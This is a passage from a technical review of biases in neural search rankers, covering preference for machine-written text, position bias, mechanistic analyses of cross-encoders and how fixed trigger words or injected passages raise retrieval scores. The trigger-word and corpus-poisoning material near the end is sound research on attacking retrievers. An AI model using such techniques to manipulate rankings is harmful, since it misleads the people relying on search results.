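If a passage becomes twice as likely to be the positive for every query, the top and bottom of the fraction both double and the score stays the same. The score therefore doesn't reward general quality or the features that good passages share.

The results fit the prediction fairly well. With in-batch negatives alone, machine-written passages took about 51% of the top five places on average, with higher places weighted more. Their share rose to 55% when each query also had a hard negative from the wider collection, and stayed at about 55% with hard negatives alone. This is the closest thing to an experimental test of the derivation, although Huang and colleagues caution that changing the negatives also changes how difficult they are and how many are actually relevant. Retrievers trained only on in-batch negatives also ranked less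 well.

It is less clear which feature of machine-written text raises retrievers' scores, but low perplexity seems at most a small part of the explanation. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that language models write predictable text and that retrievers have learned to score predictable text as more relevant. Huang and colleagues found some support for this in MS MARCO, whose positives have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, just as rewrites have lower perplexity than originals. But when they compared perplexity with the scores of five retrievers over about 57.6 million query-document pairs, they found correlations between −0.021 and −0.033, the strongest of which accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders instead of a separate language model, and found that it agreed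 with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

There is much less evidence about cross-encoders. A dense retriever computes a passage's vector without the query, while a cross-encoder reads the two together, so it need not share the dense retriever's preferences. Both kinds of ranker are trained on the same labels with similar losses, and Dai and colleagues did find the bias toward rewritten text in rerankers. But the experiments that trace this bias to MS MARCO and to the choice of negatives used only dense retrievers. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also reports that a reranker built on a large language model showed no strong preference for rewritten text in the one configuration tested.

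### Scoring passages with the wrong query

Removing the query or replacing it with an unrelated one would show most directly how much a cross-encoder's score depends on the document alone. None of the experiments described here does this with a trained cross-encoder.

Leaving the query blank is a cruder test than using unrelated queries, because ordinary training data contains no empty queries and an odd result would prove little. One could instead estimate each passage's document effect by averaging its scores over a thousand random queries, then check whether a passage quality model also gives high ratings to the passages with high averages.

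That would still leave the question of whether the preference matters in practice. Nearly all random queries are hopeless matches for a given passage, and a ranker might distinguish between passages there but not among serious candidates. Suppose that passage A averages one point more than passage B over the random queries. The next step would be to collect other queries for which BM25 returns both passages and assessors gave both the same grade, and to fit

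$$s(q,A) - s(q,B) \approx b\,(\hat\beta_A - \hat\beta_B)$$

over many such pairs, where β̂ is the estimated document effect. If *b* is close to 1, the preference carries over in full to the comparisons that decide a ranking. If it is close to 0, the preference exists only where it can do no harm.

MacAvaney and colleagues' fluency pairs would make an easy first test. Each pair currently has a noun phrase from its own sentences as the query, and one could replace it with a phrase from another pair. If the cross-encoders still preferred the corrected sentence, a clearer match with the query could not be the reason, because neither sentence would match it. Trigger words are harder to test this way because almost any query might have some faint connection with "childbirth" or "Wikipedia". A grammatical correction doesn't introduce a new subject, so it is much less likely to create such a connection.

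## Why does it matter where in the document the words stand?

Wang and colleagues usually added their tokens at the start of a document. In a separate test on ClueWeb09, they compared six placements of five tokens: the start, the middle, the end, random points, and the points where the score had its highest or lowest gradient. The gradient estimates how strongly the score responds to a small change in the token at that point. Tokens at the start shifted documents much further than tokens anywhere else, including the high-gradient points. The paper plots these results but doesn't print the values. Wang and colleagues guessed that BERT rankers associate words at the beginning with higher relevance, but left the question for later work.

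Wang and colleagues used only the part of each document that fits within the ranker's 512-token limit, so "the end" presumably means the end of that part. If so, the tokens there reached the ranker and still had less effect, and the limit doesn't explain the difference. On a real search engine with the same limit, words at the true end of a long page would have no effect, because the ranker would never receive them.

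Favoring the beginning of a whole web page could be reasonable, since the title and opening lines usually state the page's subject. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, by Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues, cites earlier studies in which the beginning of news articles and web pages mattered more for relevance. Hofstätter and colleagues assume, however, that no position within a passage of a few sentences deserves special weight, so passages are better for testing whether rankers overvalue the start.

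### The same text in three places

In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) took BM25's top 100 passages for each of the 43 TREC 2019 queries and inserted a span from another passage before, in the middle of, or after each one. Assessors had graded the span's source passage 2 or 3 for the query ("relevant"), graded it 0 or 1 ("related"), or judged it for a different query ("unrelated").

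The rankers were BM25, monoT5, the dense retriever Contriever, and ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token and compares query and passage token by token. The table shows the average number of places a passage gained.

| Inserted span | Place | BM25 | monoT5 | ColBERT | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | before | +5.2 | +18.1 | +16.8 | +17.1 |
| | middle | +5.2 | +17.0 | +15.7 | +14.1 |
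| | after | +5.2 | +15.9 | +14.5 | +12.4 |
| Related | before | +0.9 | +7.5 | +7.3 | +7.6 |
| | middle | +0.9 | +8.2 | +7.8 | +7.1 |
| | after | +0.9 | +8.5 | +7.7 | +6.9 |
| Unrelated | before | −18.1 | −9.1 | −5.8 | −13.6 |
| | middle | −18.1 | −4.7 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| | after | −18.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −4.9 |

BM25 ignores word order, so its figures don't change with the place. For monoT5, an unrelated span costs 9.1 places at the start and only 1.9 at the end, a reduction of almost 80%. A relevant span loses just 12% of its gain when it moves from the start to the end. If position simply multiplied the effect of a text, both figures would shrink by the same proportion. The monoT5 results fit a multiplier plus a constant much better:

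$$\text{gain at the end} \;\approx\; 0.65 \times \text{gain at the start} \;+\; 4$$

This gives 15.8, 8.9 and −1.9 places for the three kinds of span, and Parry and colleagues measured 15.9, 8.5 and −1.9. ColBERT and Contriever roughly follow similar lines, with multipliers of about 0.63 and 0.56 and constants of about 4 and 3. Three points are weak evidence for a line, and places in a ranking are not scores, so this is only a convenient description.

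A natural interpretation of the constant is that text inserted at the start gets more weight but pushes the whole original passage back, which reduces that passage's weight. Text added at the end leaves the passage where it was. By the formula, inserting a text at the start improves the document's monoT5 ranking more than inserting it at the end only if the text is worth more than about 11 places at the start. Relevant spans exceed that threshold, while related spans fall short of it and did slightly better at the end.

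The start is also less reliable than the end. A relevant span at the start raised monoT5's score for about 72% of passages, compared with about 83% at the end (assuming few exact ties), although the average gain was larger at the start in some cases.

Parry and colleagues also inserted five promotional sentences that Wikipedia's editors had rejected, on subjects such as a vodka brand and a laptop. Like a trigger, each sentence was inserted unchanged for every query, but nobody had searched for sentences that would raise scores. In monoT5's rankings, they lowered a passage's rank by an average of 12.9 places at the start and 4.6 at the end, so putting an arbitrary sentence first evidently doesn't make it a trigger.

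A string that raises scores can work much better at the start of a passage. In the experiments with hand-picked words, Parry and colleagues found that five copies of "relevant:" at the start lifted passages by an average of 64 places out of 1,000 for the base-sized monoT5 on the 2019 queries. monoT5 rankers generally penalised words at the end, but the best position varied with the word and the size of the model. For the largest monoT5, which has three billion weights, "relevant:" did best at a random point in the passage, but even there it lowered passages by 4 places on the 2019 queries.

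### Does relevance spread from one sentence to the next?

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly propose an explanation that they call attention bleed-through, after the attention layers in which tokens take in information from one another. If a relevant sentence comes first, they suggest, some of its positive influence passes to the text that follows, so that unrelated text does less harm there. For a query *q* and two texts, of which *t*<sub>1</sub> is the more relevant, they predict

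$$s(q,\, t_1 \oplus t_0) > s(q,\, t_0 \oplus t_1)$$

One experiment used a separate language model to find the sentence in each passage most similar to the query, then inserted spans directly before or after it. With monoT5, an unrelated span lowered the passage's rank by 6.9 places when inserted before that sentence and by 3.0 when inserted after it. The drops were 3.7 and 0.0 places for ColBERT, and 10.4 and 5.8 for Contriever.

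These results agree with the hypothesis, but also with a simpler one, that the ranker gives more weight to early text. A span inserted before the best sentence is closer to the start of the document and pushes the best sentence further back. A ranker that favored early text would therefore satisfy the inequality even if sentences didn't influence each other. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the direction of the effect, because attention runs both ways in BERT and in the part of T5 that processes the input, so a relevant sentence can influence the text before it as well as the text after it.

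Replacing text instead of inserting it would separate the two explanations, because every other sentence would stay in place. The experiment would use two versions of each passage, one with the most relevant sentence second and one with it fourth, and overwrite the third sentence in both with unrelated text. If only the unrelated text's distance from the start matters, the score should drop by about the same amount in both versions. If a relevant sentence makes the model treat the text after it as more relevant, the score should drop less when that sentence comes second.

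### Answers come early in MS MARCO

A more ordinary explanation lies in the training data, since answers tend to come early in MS MARCO's marked passages. Hofstätter and colleagues found answers spread almost evenly in SQuAD, whose annotators wrote questions while looking at a passage. The difference may arise because MS MARCO's editors worked from a list of passages. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators saw one query and one passage at a time, and they selected answers evenly from all parts of the passage.

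When answers tend to come early in the positives, the loss-minimising score favours early matches. In an invented example, 60% of positives have their best match with the query in the first third and 15% have it in the last third, while the best matches in negatives are spread equally across the thirds. A match in the first third then changes the score by log(0.60/0.333) = +0.59 points, and one in the last third by log(0.15/0.333) = −0.80. Two passages that answer a question equally well would therefore score 1.4 points apart because of where the answer stands.

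To test whether rankers learn this, Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random point and swapped the two parts. This rotation leaves the words unchanged but spreads the answers almost evenly through the passages. They trained rankers on original or rotated passages and tested each on both. The table gives nDCG@10 for a cross-encoder and a dense retriever, both built from a small version of BERT.

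| Ranker | Training passages | Tested on original | Tested on rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | original | .432 | .395 |
| Cross-encoder | rotated | .416 | .415 |
| Dense retriever | original | .373 | .329 |
| Dense retriever | rotated | .362 | .364 |

The lower scores on MS MARCO probably come from a learned preference for early answers. Rotation also breaks a sentence in most passages, but that damage is probably not the cause, because the same operation barely lowered the score of a cross-encoder trained on SQuAD (.908 to .902). An ordinary test would not reveal the preference and would even favor it, because the ranker trained on original passages scores higher on the original test set.

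Position encodings, the vectors that tell a Transformer where each token stands, are another possible cause. Hofstätter and colleagues studied them in TK, a small ranker whose final scoring step ignores word order, so position can affect the score only through the word vectors. They compared the vectors of the same word across different passages. After training on original MS MARCO passages, the vectors were on average 0.176 less similar when the word stood at different positions than when it stood at the same position, but this difference was only 0.021 after training on rotated passages. Position encodings allow a ranker to use position, but since both versions of TK had the same kind, the training data largely determined how much TK used it. Replacing them with encodings of relative position brought no improvement.

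### Moving the answers on purpose

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, ran the most direct test of whether the bias comes from training data or model architecture. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. They then trained eight models as dense retrievers on about 41,000 examples each, with the answers always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly across the three positions.

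All eight models came to favour the part of a text that had held the answers during training. For questions whose answer began within a text's first 100 characters, a retriever built on the language model Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG@10 of 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. For answers that began after character 500, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. One of the eight models followed the same pattern even though it has no position encodings. It can still infer some order because each token receives information only from the tokens before it.

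Yu and colleagues summarise the bias with the position sensitivity index, which compares a ranker's lowest and highest scores across answer positions:

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s)}{\max(s)}$$

A value of 0 means position makes no difference. With evenly divided answers, the index for Qwen3-0.6B was 0.068, compared with 0.409 in its worst skewed condition. Architecture still had some influence. Before this training, the models that read in both directions leaned slightly towards the beginning and the others towards the end, and some of them kept traces of those leanings afterwards.

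The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of the bias in a dense retriever. However, its questions were synthetic, and it doesn't show that the early position of answers in MS MARCO caused the bias in monoT5 or in Wang and colleagues' rankers. The rotation experiment did use MS MARCO and a cross-encoder, and together the two experiments make training data the best-supported explanation so far.

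Here too, models with the bias can score higher on standard tests. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence is mostly near the start of the document, training on early answers gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.491, compared with 0.357 for training on answers evenly divided among positions. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, training on evenly divided answers did better (0.393 against 0.351).

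### Are cross-encoders less affected?

Cross-encoders are hardly affected by where the answer appears in a passage, according to *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025). The paper groups SQuAD questions by where the answer starts and measures how well each system finds the right passage, using nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 for answers in the first 100 characters and 71.1 for answers after character 500. A version of ColBERT fell from 91.9 to 84.6. The cross-encoder bge-reranker-v2-m3 went from 93.5 to 94.5, and two other cross-encoders were about as steady. All three were also steady on longer web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, on which ColBERT fell from 88.7 to 64.3.

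Hofstätter and colleagues' cross-encoder lost a little less from rotation than the dense retriever did (0.037 against 0.044). Because a cross-encoder reads the passage together with the query, it can match the query to an answer anywhere in the passage. The newer cross-encoders may also have learned from more varied data. Scores around 94 also leave little room for a bias to show, since a passage with the right answer may easily outrank the others even if it loses some points because the answer comes late.

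More importantly for triggers, a cross-encoder could be perfect at finding late answers and still add points for an irrelevant word like "tornadoes" at the start. In Parry and colleagues' insertion test, moving an unrelated span from the start to the end made a difference of 7.2 places for monoT5, 6.2 for ColBERT and 8.7 for Contriever. The cross-encoder, monoT5, had no clear advantage.

For dense retrievers, the evidence of bias is much broader. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) placed the same evidence sentence at different points in a document and found that scores were consistently lower when it was away from the beginning. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, compared ten models on 310 datasets in ten languages. They grouped documents by length to avoid mistaking the difficulty of long texts for a position effect. The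 average sensitivity index rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those of more than 1,536. Most models did best with early answers, but NV-Embed-v2 did best with late ones. They found no clear link with model size or type of attention, and did not test cross-encoders.

The most sensitive position depends on the kind of model. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted random sentences into highly relevant passages. With the dense retriever BGE-base, the altered passage stayed in the top five 34% of the time when the sentence came first and 60% when it came last. Large language models that graded passages usually showed the opposite pattern, giving high grades more often when the unrelated sentence came first.

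### Why the start suits a fixed trigger

The best place for a word can depend on the query. In a passage that lists ten yoga poses, the first line may matter most for the query "can you do yoga from a chair", while the seventh pose may matter most for a question about a stiff neck. Without knowing the query, nobody can tell which sentence to put the word next to, but the start of the passage is the same place for every query.

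A rough formula shows how position and the choice of words combine. Let *v* be what a trigger's words are worth to the ranker for a given query, *k* the weight it gives to the place where they stand, and *c* the cost of pushing other text back. Then

$$\Delta_t(q,d) \;\approx\; k_{\text{place}}(q)\,v_t(q) \;-\; c_{\text{place}}(q,d)$$

Position acts mainly as a multiplier on *v*. If *v* is zero, no position produces a gain, which fits the failure of the promotional sentences. If *v* is positive for most queries, as it seems to be for favoured tokens, a position with a high *k* for most queries makes the effect large and fairly uniform. A position in the middle might have a high *k* for some queries and a low one for others, and more of the trigger's effect would then come from the interaction. No experiment has measured how much *k* varies between queries at the start of a document.

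It is also uncertain whether *k* applies to words unrelated to the query. Early answers in the training data reward a ranker for scoring early *matches* higher, and the ranker might learn only that. "Tornadoes" would then gain nothing from being at the start of a page about mortgages. Unrelated spans do damage at the start, but this doesn't show whether *k* applies to them, because they push the matching text back and *c* alone could explain the damage.

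Gains are better evidence because displacement reduces them. "Relevant:" produced far larger gains at the start of a passage than at the end, but the word is part of monoT5's prompt, which may make its placement a special case. Wang and colleagues' placement test doesn't have this problem, but it appears to have used tokens chosen for each query, and about half of their promoting tokens were query words.

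Hofstätter and colleagues' two cross-encoders could provide a cleaner test. One was trained on original passages and the other on rotated ones, so the second is unlikely to favor the start. A researcher could find a trigger that works on both and add it at the start, in the middle or at the end of a passage. If training on passages with early answers makes rankers give more weight to everything at the start, the trigger should raise scores most there with the first cross-encoder and about equally in all three positions with the second. It should still raise scores with both, because rotating a passage doesn't change which words it contains.

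## What do the network's internals show about how a trigger could reach the score?

The experiments so far changed a ranker's input or training data and measured how its scores changed. Researchers can also trace how a single word affects the score through the network's internals. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) did this in *Pathway to Relevance* for words that match the query. They concluded that their ranker computes something close to BM25, except that it also counts words similar in meaning to the query's. If so, "tornadoes" should add nothing to the score of a page about mortgages when the query is unrelated to tornadoes. If it does, the word must either be counted as a match or affect the score by a path that they did not trace.

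### Copying part of one run into another

They studied a small BERT-style cross-encoder, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, which has 12 layers and about 33 million weights and was trained on MS MARCO. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For each token *j*, a head computes a weight for every token *i* in the input:

$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{jk}}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad z_{ji} = \frac{(W_Q x_j)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{h}}$$

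Here *x* is a token's vector, *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are learned matrices, and *h* is the number of dimensions the head works in. Token *j* receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and is said to "attend" most to those with the largest weights. The weights for each *j* add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

Activation patching runs a network on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies the output of one component from the second run into the first. If the score moves towards the second run's score, the component carries the difference between the inputs. Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score using path patching, a finer version that tests a direct connection between two components while holding everything else fixed.

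The inputs came from 10,000 MS MARCO query-document pairs. A document such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" got one extra word, either from the query ("Quebec") or similar to a word in it ("Toronto").

### From matching words to a score

The full BM25 formula is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\big(1 - b + b\,|d|/\text{avgdl}\big)}$$

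TF (term frequency) is the number of times the query word *t* occurs in the document. IDF (inverse document frequency) is high for words that few documents contain. The fraction rises more slowly with each repetition of *t* (saturation) and is smaller in documents longer than the average length, avgdl. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* set the strength of these two effects.

The ranker first finds matches between the query and the document, using thirteen "matching heads" spread over the first nine layers. These heads attend from each query word to identical or similar words in the document. The total attention from a query word to the document therefore works as a soft term frequency, in which "Toronto" counts as a partial occurrence of "Quebec". When Lu and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their average values, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from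 5.15 to −4.39.

Saturation and the length effect appear in the same heads. Attention to a query word jumps when the word first occurs and then levels off, and it falls as irrelevant sentences lengthen the document. Some of this follows from the arithmetic of attention. Suppose that each of *n* copies of a word contributes *w* to the sum in the denominator and all the other tokens together contribute *R*. The copies then receive a share of

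$$\frac{nw}{nw + R} = \frac{n}{n + R/w}$$

which has the same shape as BM25's fraction. With *w* = *R*, the share is 0.50 for one copy, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. A longer document has a larger *R*, which reduces the share. Any head that favours matches would behave roughly like this, so these two effects are weaker evidence for a learned BM25 than they may look.

The word vectors already contain a rarity signal before the first layer. Lu and colleagues decomposed the matrix of word vectors to find its strongest pattern, which assigns one number to each of the 30,522 tokens. That number has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. To test whether the ranker uses it, they scored documents that just repeated one word, such as "computer computer computer" or "science science science", against queries such as "computer science department number". Editing the number to make "computer" look rarer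 raised the score of the "computer" document more than that of the "science" document.

Two heads in the ninth and tenth layers then spread the match information of the rarer query words across the whole query. Four heads in the eleventh layer, the "relevance scoring heads", pass this information from the query words to the marker at the front of the input, whose vector gives the score. One of the four attends mostly to the rarest query words and another to the most common. Copying these four heads' outputs had nearly the same pattern of effects for exact and similar matches (a correlation of 0.99), although exact matches changed the score more.

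### How much of the score does the formula recover?

To check the whole account, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the ranker's scores for queries of up to five tokens:

$$\hat{s}(q,d) = c_0 + \sum_i \big[\,a_i r_i + b_i M_i(d) + c_i\, r_i M_i(d)\,\big]$$

For the *i*th query token, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rarity value stored in its word vector, and *M<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) is its total attention to the document through the 13 matching heads. Their product corresponds to IDF times TF. On pairs not used to fit the formula, its output correlated at 0.82 with the ranker's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25.

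Squaring these correlations shows that a linear prediction from the formula accounts for about 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 18% for BM25. Lu and colleagues suggest several causes for the third that the formula leaves unexplained: the network isn't linear, other heads or the feed-forward layers (which process each token's vector separately) may contribute, and the ranker may use knowledge from pretraining.

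The 67% is also generous as a measure of ranking. The first term in the brackets depends only on the query, so it helps to predict scores without affecting the order of the documents. An earlier version of the paper, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, includes a more relevant test. For 12 other collections, the formula, refitted for each query length, reordered BM25's top ten results. The median correlation with the ranker's scores was 0.84, but the rankings were less impressive:

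| Ordering of the top ten | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.527 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.510 |
| Fitted formula | 0.451 |
| Formula with random features | 0.350 |

The formula recovered about 63% of the cross-encoder's lead over random features. The cross-encoder didn't beat BM25 here either, so this was a poor setting for showing what it adds. The two versions also report different results on length. In the earlier one, irrelevant sentences increased the attention to document words.

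For triggers, the choice of inputs matters more than the fit. Every pair of inputs in the patching experiments differed by a word that matched the query. A component that responds to whether a passage reads like an encyclopedia, for example, would have nearly the same output in both runs, so copying that output would change almost nothing. The method could therefore find the parts that handle matches but would almost certainly miss any that score the document alone. Those parts, if they exist, would contribute to the unexplained third.

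### Do other cross-encoders work the same way?

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) compares the same MiniLM ranker with two cross-encoders of Nogueira and Cho's type, built from BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers). The study examines which components matter, how information moves between query and document, what that information consists of, and when a relevance signal appears in the front marker. It uses TREC queries from 2019 to 2022 and six other collections, including some from finance and biomedicine. The BERT-base ranker is especially relevant here because Wang and colleagues also used BERT-base to build the rankers that the triggers "tornadoes" and "acceptable" affected.

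Vast and colleagues looked for the important components by gradually changing the input from padding to the real text and calculating how much each component contributed to the relevant passage's lead over a non-relevant one. Eight of the ten most important heads in MiniLM were matching heads on Lu and colleagues' list. This is good support for the matching account because it comes from a different method and different data. In the BERT-base ranker, only four of the top ten heads had a distinctive matching pattern. Some of the others probably help to interpret words in context, but Vast and colleagues say they don't yet understand them all.

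In all three rankers, attention heads in the early and middle layers mostly matched identical words, while later heads matched words with related meanings. Information from the document then collected in the query tokens and moved to the front marker only in the last few layers. Vast and colleagues tested this by setting the marker's attention to zero from the first layer through a chosen layer. Ranking quality dropped substantially only when the zeroed layers extended into the last few. This pattern was clearest in MiniLM and the BERT-base ranker.

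When the final scoring step was instead applied to the marker's vector after each layer of the BERT-base ranker, relevant and non-relevant passages began to separate much earlier, around layer 3. Both results can be right, because losing early information in the marker may not matter if the same information arrives again later. The scoring step was also never trained on vectors from those layers.

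In the final transfer, the marker in MiniLM receives information mostly from the query tokens. In the two BERT rankers, it receives information from both the query and the document, which gives a document word, such as a trigger, a direct route to the score.

In another experiment, Vast and colleagues tested what isolated words can do. They blocked all attention within and between the query and the document in every layer, but let the marker keep attending to both. On the TREC queries, all three rankers then ranked documents no better than chance. If single words raised the score by themselves and were also a good sign of relevance, the rankers should have done better. But a word can raise the score without being a sign of relevance, as Wang and colleagues' promoting words apparently did, so a ranking that is random with respect to relevance could still strongly favour particular words.

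### Signals that a passage is not relevant

Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM may work partly by starting from "relevant" and lowering the score when there is evidence against the document. In one experiment, they gave each ranker a query and an unrelated document, blocked all attention except the front marker's attention to itself, and raised that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's estimated probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92), while the two BERT rankers showed no steady trend. A version of MiniLM trained on harder negatives predicted "relevant" at every weight.

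This test used a single pair and put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The attention patterns provide some independent support. A few MiniLM heads, in every collection, attend more strongly between query and document when the passage is *not* relevant. These heads don't pick out identical words. The BERT-base ranker has some similar heads, but their attention is stronger only from document words to the query.

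If such signals exist, a trigger could raise a score by weakening the evidence against the document, for example by drawing attention away from the words that provide it, without adding any evidence of relevance. A demoting word could do the opposite. The fitted formula does not adequately explain why "acceptable" lowers scores. An unrelated word can lower the formula's output only by diluting the matches, and random words would dilute them just as much, but they had much less effect.

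### A false match or another path?

One hypothesis is that triggers work through the matching heads. These heads could be responding to similarity, if most queries are faintly related to one of the trigger's words. This would fit Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly's insertion test, in which related text improved a passage's rank and unrelated text usually worsened it.

A word might also attract attention from every query word, similar or not. Write *u<sub>j</sub>* for *W<sub>Q</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, *k<sub>i</sub>* for *W<sub>K</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* and *ū* for the average of *u<sub>j</sub>* over all query words. The value that determines the attention weight then splits in two:

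$$u_j \cdot k_i = \bar{u}\cdot k_i + (u_j - \bar{u})\cdot k_i$$

The first part depends only on the document word. If it is large, the word would draw attention from almost any query, and the fitted formula would count that attention as a match. This could happen in the matching heads because the similarity of the two words accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in attention (the average correlation is 0.50).

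Rarity may explain part of such a pull, but it can't explain all of it. Vast and colleagues cite earlier research in which BERT's early heads attended mainly to rare tokens, and "tornadoes" is infrequent in the corpus. But "townland" and "gmina" were among the demoting tokens, even though they are surely rarer than most words. Also, "important" is a common word, and it raised passages in Parry and colleagues' test.

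The other hypothesis is that the trigger bypasses the matching heads. Its words could change how the network represents the rest of the document, making it look more like an encyclopedia page. This information could then pass to the front marker without any comparison with the query. A learned document prior would take such a path, as would a trigger that suppresses evidence against the document.

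| | False match | Path outside the matching heads |
|---|---|---|
| Query words' attention to the trigger in matching heads | higher than to other unrelated words | no higher |
| Score gain if one blocks that attention | mostly disappears | mostly remains |
| Gain for different queries | larger for queries similar to the trigger, or uniform if the word attracts every query | mostly uniform |
| Passage quality model's score | no particular reason to change | rises, if the path is a learned prior |
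| Rankers most affected | MiniLM about as much as BERT-base | perhaps BERT-base more, since its marker also attends to the document |

A uniform gain fits both hypotheses, so the third row only partly distinguishes them. The last row is also a weak prediction, because in MiniLM the query tokens could pick up information about the document's style and pass it on. Both paths may operate together, or different trigger words may work through different paths.

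### Injected words

Neither study follows a trigger through a ranker. In the closest experiment, Lu and colleagues inserted offensive words into documents and kept the 17,537 cases in which the word raised the score significantly. They then edited the word's vector to make the word look much more common. After the edit, the document with the inserted word scored below the original in 80.4% of these cases. The edit barely affected the ranker's general performance, lowering nDCG by 1.4%.

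This result seems to favour the idea that a rare word draws attention to itself. In the fitted formula, only the rarity of *query* words counts, so a rarity signal in an unrelated document word shouldn't matter. But the edit was drastic. Lu and colleagues give a scaling factor of −1,200 as an example, compared with at most 40 in their test with "computer" and "science". A change that large may erase most of what distinguishes the word from any other, and the score would then fall whichever property had raised it. The selected cases also don't show how often an offensive word raises the score, or whether the same word does so for many queries, as a trigger must.

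Patching could test the two hypotheses directly if the inputs differed by a trigger instead of a matching word. One run would use the document with trigger *t*, and the other would use it with a neutral filler *n* of the same number of tokens, so that all the other words keep their positions. A researcher would then copy from the first run into the second only what the query tokens receive from the document through the matching heads. If *s*′ is the resulting score, the share of the gain that passes through those heads is

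$$\rho = \frac{s' - s(q,\, d \oplus n)}{s(q,\, d \oplus t) - s(q,\, d \oplus n)}$$

Suppose the filler version scores 2.0, the trigger version 5.0 and the patched run 4.4. Then ρ is 0.8, and most of the gain depends on something that the ranker treats as a match. A value near 0 would point to another path. The calculation would have to cover many unrelated queries. The shares for different paths needn't add up to 1, because the parts of a network interact. MiniLM is the easiest ranker to start with because its matching heads are known, but someone would first have to check that a fixed trigger moves its scores at all. For a ranker like Wang and colleagues', the matching heads would have to be located first, and Vast and colleagues' results for BERT-base already suggest several candidates.

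## Do dense retrievers and rankers built on large language models share the weakness?

Estimating how much of a document's score would stay the same for any query takes many runs of a cross-encoder. For a dense retriever, one multiplication is enough. Its score is usually the inner product of the query vector *q* and the document vector *d*, written *q* · *d*, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. A document's average score over *n* queries is therefore

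$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot d \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)\cdot d \;=\; m\cdot d$$

where *m* is the average of the query vectors. The document effect is *m* · *d* minus the average of that quantity over all documents. If a trigger moves a document's vector from *d* to *d* + δ, the score for one query changes by

$$q\cdot\delta \;=\; m\cdot\delta \;+\; (q-m)\cdot\delta$$

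The first part is the change in the document effect, and the second is the interaction. A trigger works on this document if it moves the vector far enough in the direction of *m*.

### Two queries in two dimensions

Real vectors often have 768 coordinates, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the query about yoga is (1, 2) and the query about mortgages is (1, −2), so *m* is (1, 0). The first coordinate represents something all queries share, and the second represents the subject.

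| Document vector | Yoga query | Mortgage query | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga passage (1, 2) | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Mortgage page (1, −2) | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Yoga passage moved 3 along *m* (4, 2) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Yoga passage at twice the length (2, 4) | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Long vector along *m* (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Moving the yoga passage along *m* adds three points to its score for each query. Doubling the length of its vector also raises its average score, but only the yoga score improves, because the negative mortgage score doubles too. Lengthening a vector raises its score for every query only if all those scores were already positive. The vector in the last row meets that condition, and it scores higher than each real document on that document's own subject, although it is about neither subject.

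Some retrievers use cosine similarity instead, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The last vector then scores only 0.45 for each query, while the yoga passage scores a perfect 1 for its own. Length no longer matters, but direction still does, and its influence depends on how widely the queries are spread. If all query vectors have length 1, then

$$|m|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} q_i\cdot q_j$$

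so the squared length of *m* is the average similarity between pairs of queries. A document vector that points along *m* has an average similarity of |*m*| to the queries. If two random queries have an average similarity of 0.04, this is 0.2. If their average similarity is 0.64, it is 0.8. Suppose that the best real passage for a typical query has a similarity of 0.85. In the first case, the vector along *m* is hopelessly behind, but in the second it is close to the top for a great many queries.

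### Hubs

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others, and hubness is the tendency of a space to contain such vectors. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, measured how extreme a hub can get. They looked for 50-token passages with the highest average score over a set of training queries, which is the same as the largest *m* · *d*. They then added one such passage to a collection and counted the test queries for which it reached the top 20. The test queries came from MS MARCO and from Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia.

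| Retriever | Learned from | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | unlabelled text | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Contriever-ms | the same, then MS MARCO labels | 0.5% | 2.4% |
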